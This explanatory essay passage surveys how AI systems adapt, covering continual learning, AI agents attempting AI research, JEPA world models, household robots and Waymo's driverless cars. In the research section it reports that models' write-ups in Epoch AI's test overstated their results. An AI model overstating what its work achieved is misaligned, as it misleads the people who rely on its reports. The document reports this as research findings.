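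A network can also lose the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of ImageNet pictures apart. With some common settings, its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, making it about as accurate as a network with no hidden layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally gives a few of the least useful units new random weights. This keeps some units uncommitted to old tasks, and the network kept learning well throughout the series.

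Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper and wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build systems that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton finds it odd that the field needs the phrase "continual learning", because people and animals have no other kind of learning. He and Javed argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any system in it that whatever the system knows is an approximation. The system therefore has to keep correcting what it knows as its circumstances change, and no training set, however large, can make these corrections in advance. They also think it is a big mistake to rely on synthetic data, because a simulator is much simpler than the world too.

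Oak Lab's goal is a network with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2,000-task experiment tested whether the network could still learn new tasks, not whether it remembered the old ones, so it does not establish that claim.

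Developers have practical answers to Sutton. They release new models every few months or even weeks, so the weights change, though not in response to one user's needs. A fixed model is also easier to test, because people use the same model the developer examined. Test-time training did well on the ARC puzzles by temporarily changing the weights, but restoring them after every puzzle prevents forgetting and also discards anything the model learned from that puzzle.

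How much the gap matters depends on the job. For a proof or a piece of software, a long record and good notes may be all the memory a system needs. The case for changing the weights is stronger for work that takes years to learn by doing, but few tests yet follow an AI system in one job for months.

### Deciding what to research

Inventing a new method is a harder test of adaptation than learning a game, and AI research is a convenient field for the test because the models already know it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen.

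The human method, SDPO, addresses a weakness in the usual training of reasoning models, which penalizes every token of a wrong solution equally. SDPO shows the model its failed attempt together with feedback, such as an error message. It then trains the model to make the same predictions without the feedback as it would make with it, so training mainly corrects the steps that went wrong.

Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about SDPO. The test covered only one method, and many human researchers would also fail to invent it on request. However, Prime Intellect found something similar when it had agents improve a training task without internet access. The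 best models ran better experiments and interpreted noisy results more carefully than the others, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's versions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

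The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial directions were close to those the human authors had taken. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and dropped them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours to spare and less than half of the $3,000 spent, although the instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

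People often propose improving such work by having other AI systems review it. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to do this, and the automatic reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. In dozens of rounds, they never recommended acceptance. The reviews did little to improve the research, because the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing a better experiment.

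The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of those accepted. But scores this low leave little doubt, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

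*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment on its own by asking models which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing on 92 pairs would give 50% with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so 60% is not far above chance. Wang repeated the test in November with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored close to chance, and Astra scored below it. Experts also disagree about what makes good research, but the models' scores did not rise as their other abilities improved.

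The likely explanation is that no program can check whether a question was worth asking. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects the newest models, like earlier ones, to do best where a program can verify the answer. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat experts at AI research tasks scored by a fixed measure, such as making a small language model train faster.

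The AI companies' own figures look much better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These results are compatible with the two rejected papers, because OpenAI's agents were given tasks that took hours and that a researcher had already decided were worth doing, while the agents in the other study had to decide repeatedly, over six days, what was worth doing.

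Research may speed up even if people don't hand over those decisions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the change, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its incremental work. If experiments are cheap enough, a system with mediocre judgment can try many ideas and keep those that raise a score.

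These failures may also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI research depends on are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that six models could not yet take over 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It also reported that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their games at the basic difficulty. Unlike a research article, though, a game has a clear measure of success.

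### Predicting what happens next in the world

Yann LeCun thinks language models fall furthest short in dealing with the physical world. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He attributes this to the model of the world that people have before their first lesson. They already know that a ball rolling into the road will keep rolling, and that a child may follow it. Text describes very little of this because people take it for granted.

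Video contains it, but predicting video pixel by pixel is wasteful. A camera in a moving car sees thousands of leaves, and nobody can predict how each one will flutter. A network that tries to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on leaves, or else produces a blur. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed predicting a learned summary instead. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, minimizes

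loss = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

Here x is what the camera sees now, y is what it sees later, and a is the action taken in between. The encoder E turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the predictor P predicts the later list from the earlier one. If E omits the leaves, P does not have to predict them.

If E gives the same list for every picture, the prediction is always perfect and the loss is zero, but the network has learned nothing. One common remedy is to encode y with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that gradient descent does not adjust directly. In practice, this keeps the lists informative.

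To choose an action, the system tries out many sequences of actions in its predictor, which produces a learned summary of the future each sequence would lead to. It picks the sequence whose summary is closest to that of a picture of the goal, carries out the first action, and then plans again. Much like the other forms of test-time adaptation, this is a search during the task, but it uses learned summaries instead of words or code.

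Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta applied the idea in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their summaries from the rest. They then used less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to train a predictor that takes actions into account. The system controlled arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that predicted the future as video.

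That is a small amount of robot data for such a result, and it supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn much of what it needs by watching instead of acting. But the tasks were simple, and for picking and placing, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the goal. The results also depended on the camera's position. LeCun has since left Meta to develop world models at a company he founded, AMI Labs.

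### Household robots and driverless cars

Other robotics researchers think the method behind language models will work for robots too, given enough varied data. In *π0.5*, the company Physical Intelligence (2025) took a network trained on pictures and text and trained it further to produce movements. The robots then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Only about 400 hours of the data came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest included data from other robots, pictures from the web and spoken instructions from people. With training data from about 100 homes, the robot did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home.

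More varied data helped here, as it had in image recognition, but the robots still made plenty of mistakes. A broader test the same year, the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, consisted of 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning entry, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), built on π0.5 and scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks. Robot data is also slow to collect. Language models could start with text that was already on the web, while most robot recordings require someone to operate the robot the whole time.

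Driverless cars are much further along. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Chollet would not count Waymo's cars as a success for deep learning alone. His textbook describes their system as a hybrid, in which neural networks recognize what is on the road and feed a three-dimensional model containing many assumptions written by engineers. The cars also needed more than the 20 hours of practice in which a teenager learns to drive. They drive better than people on the streets they serve, so they exceed human level there if only performance counts, but they are far behind by Chollet's definition, which also takes experience into account.

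The cars have the most trouble with unusual situations. On November 11, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It stopped its driverless freeway trips nationwide but kept the cars running on city streets.
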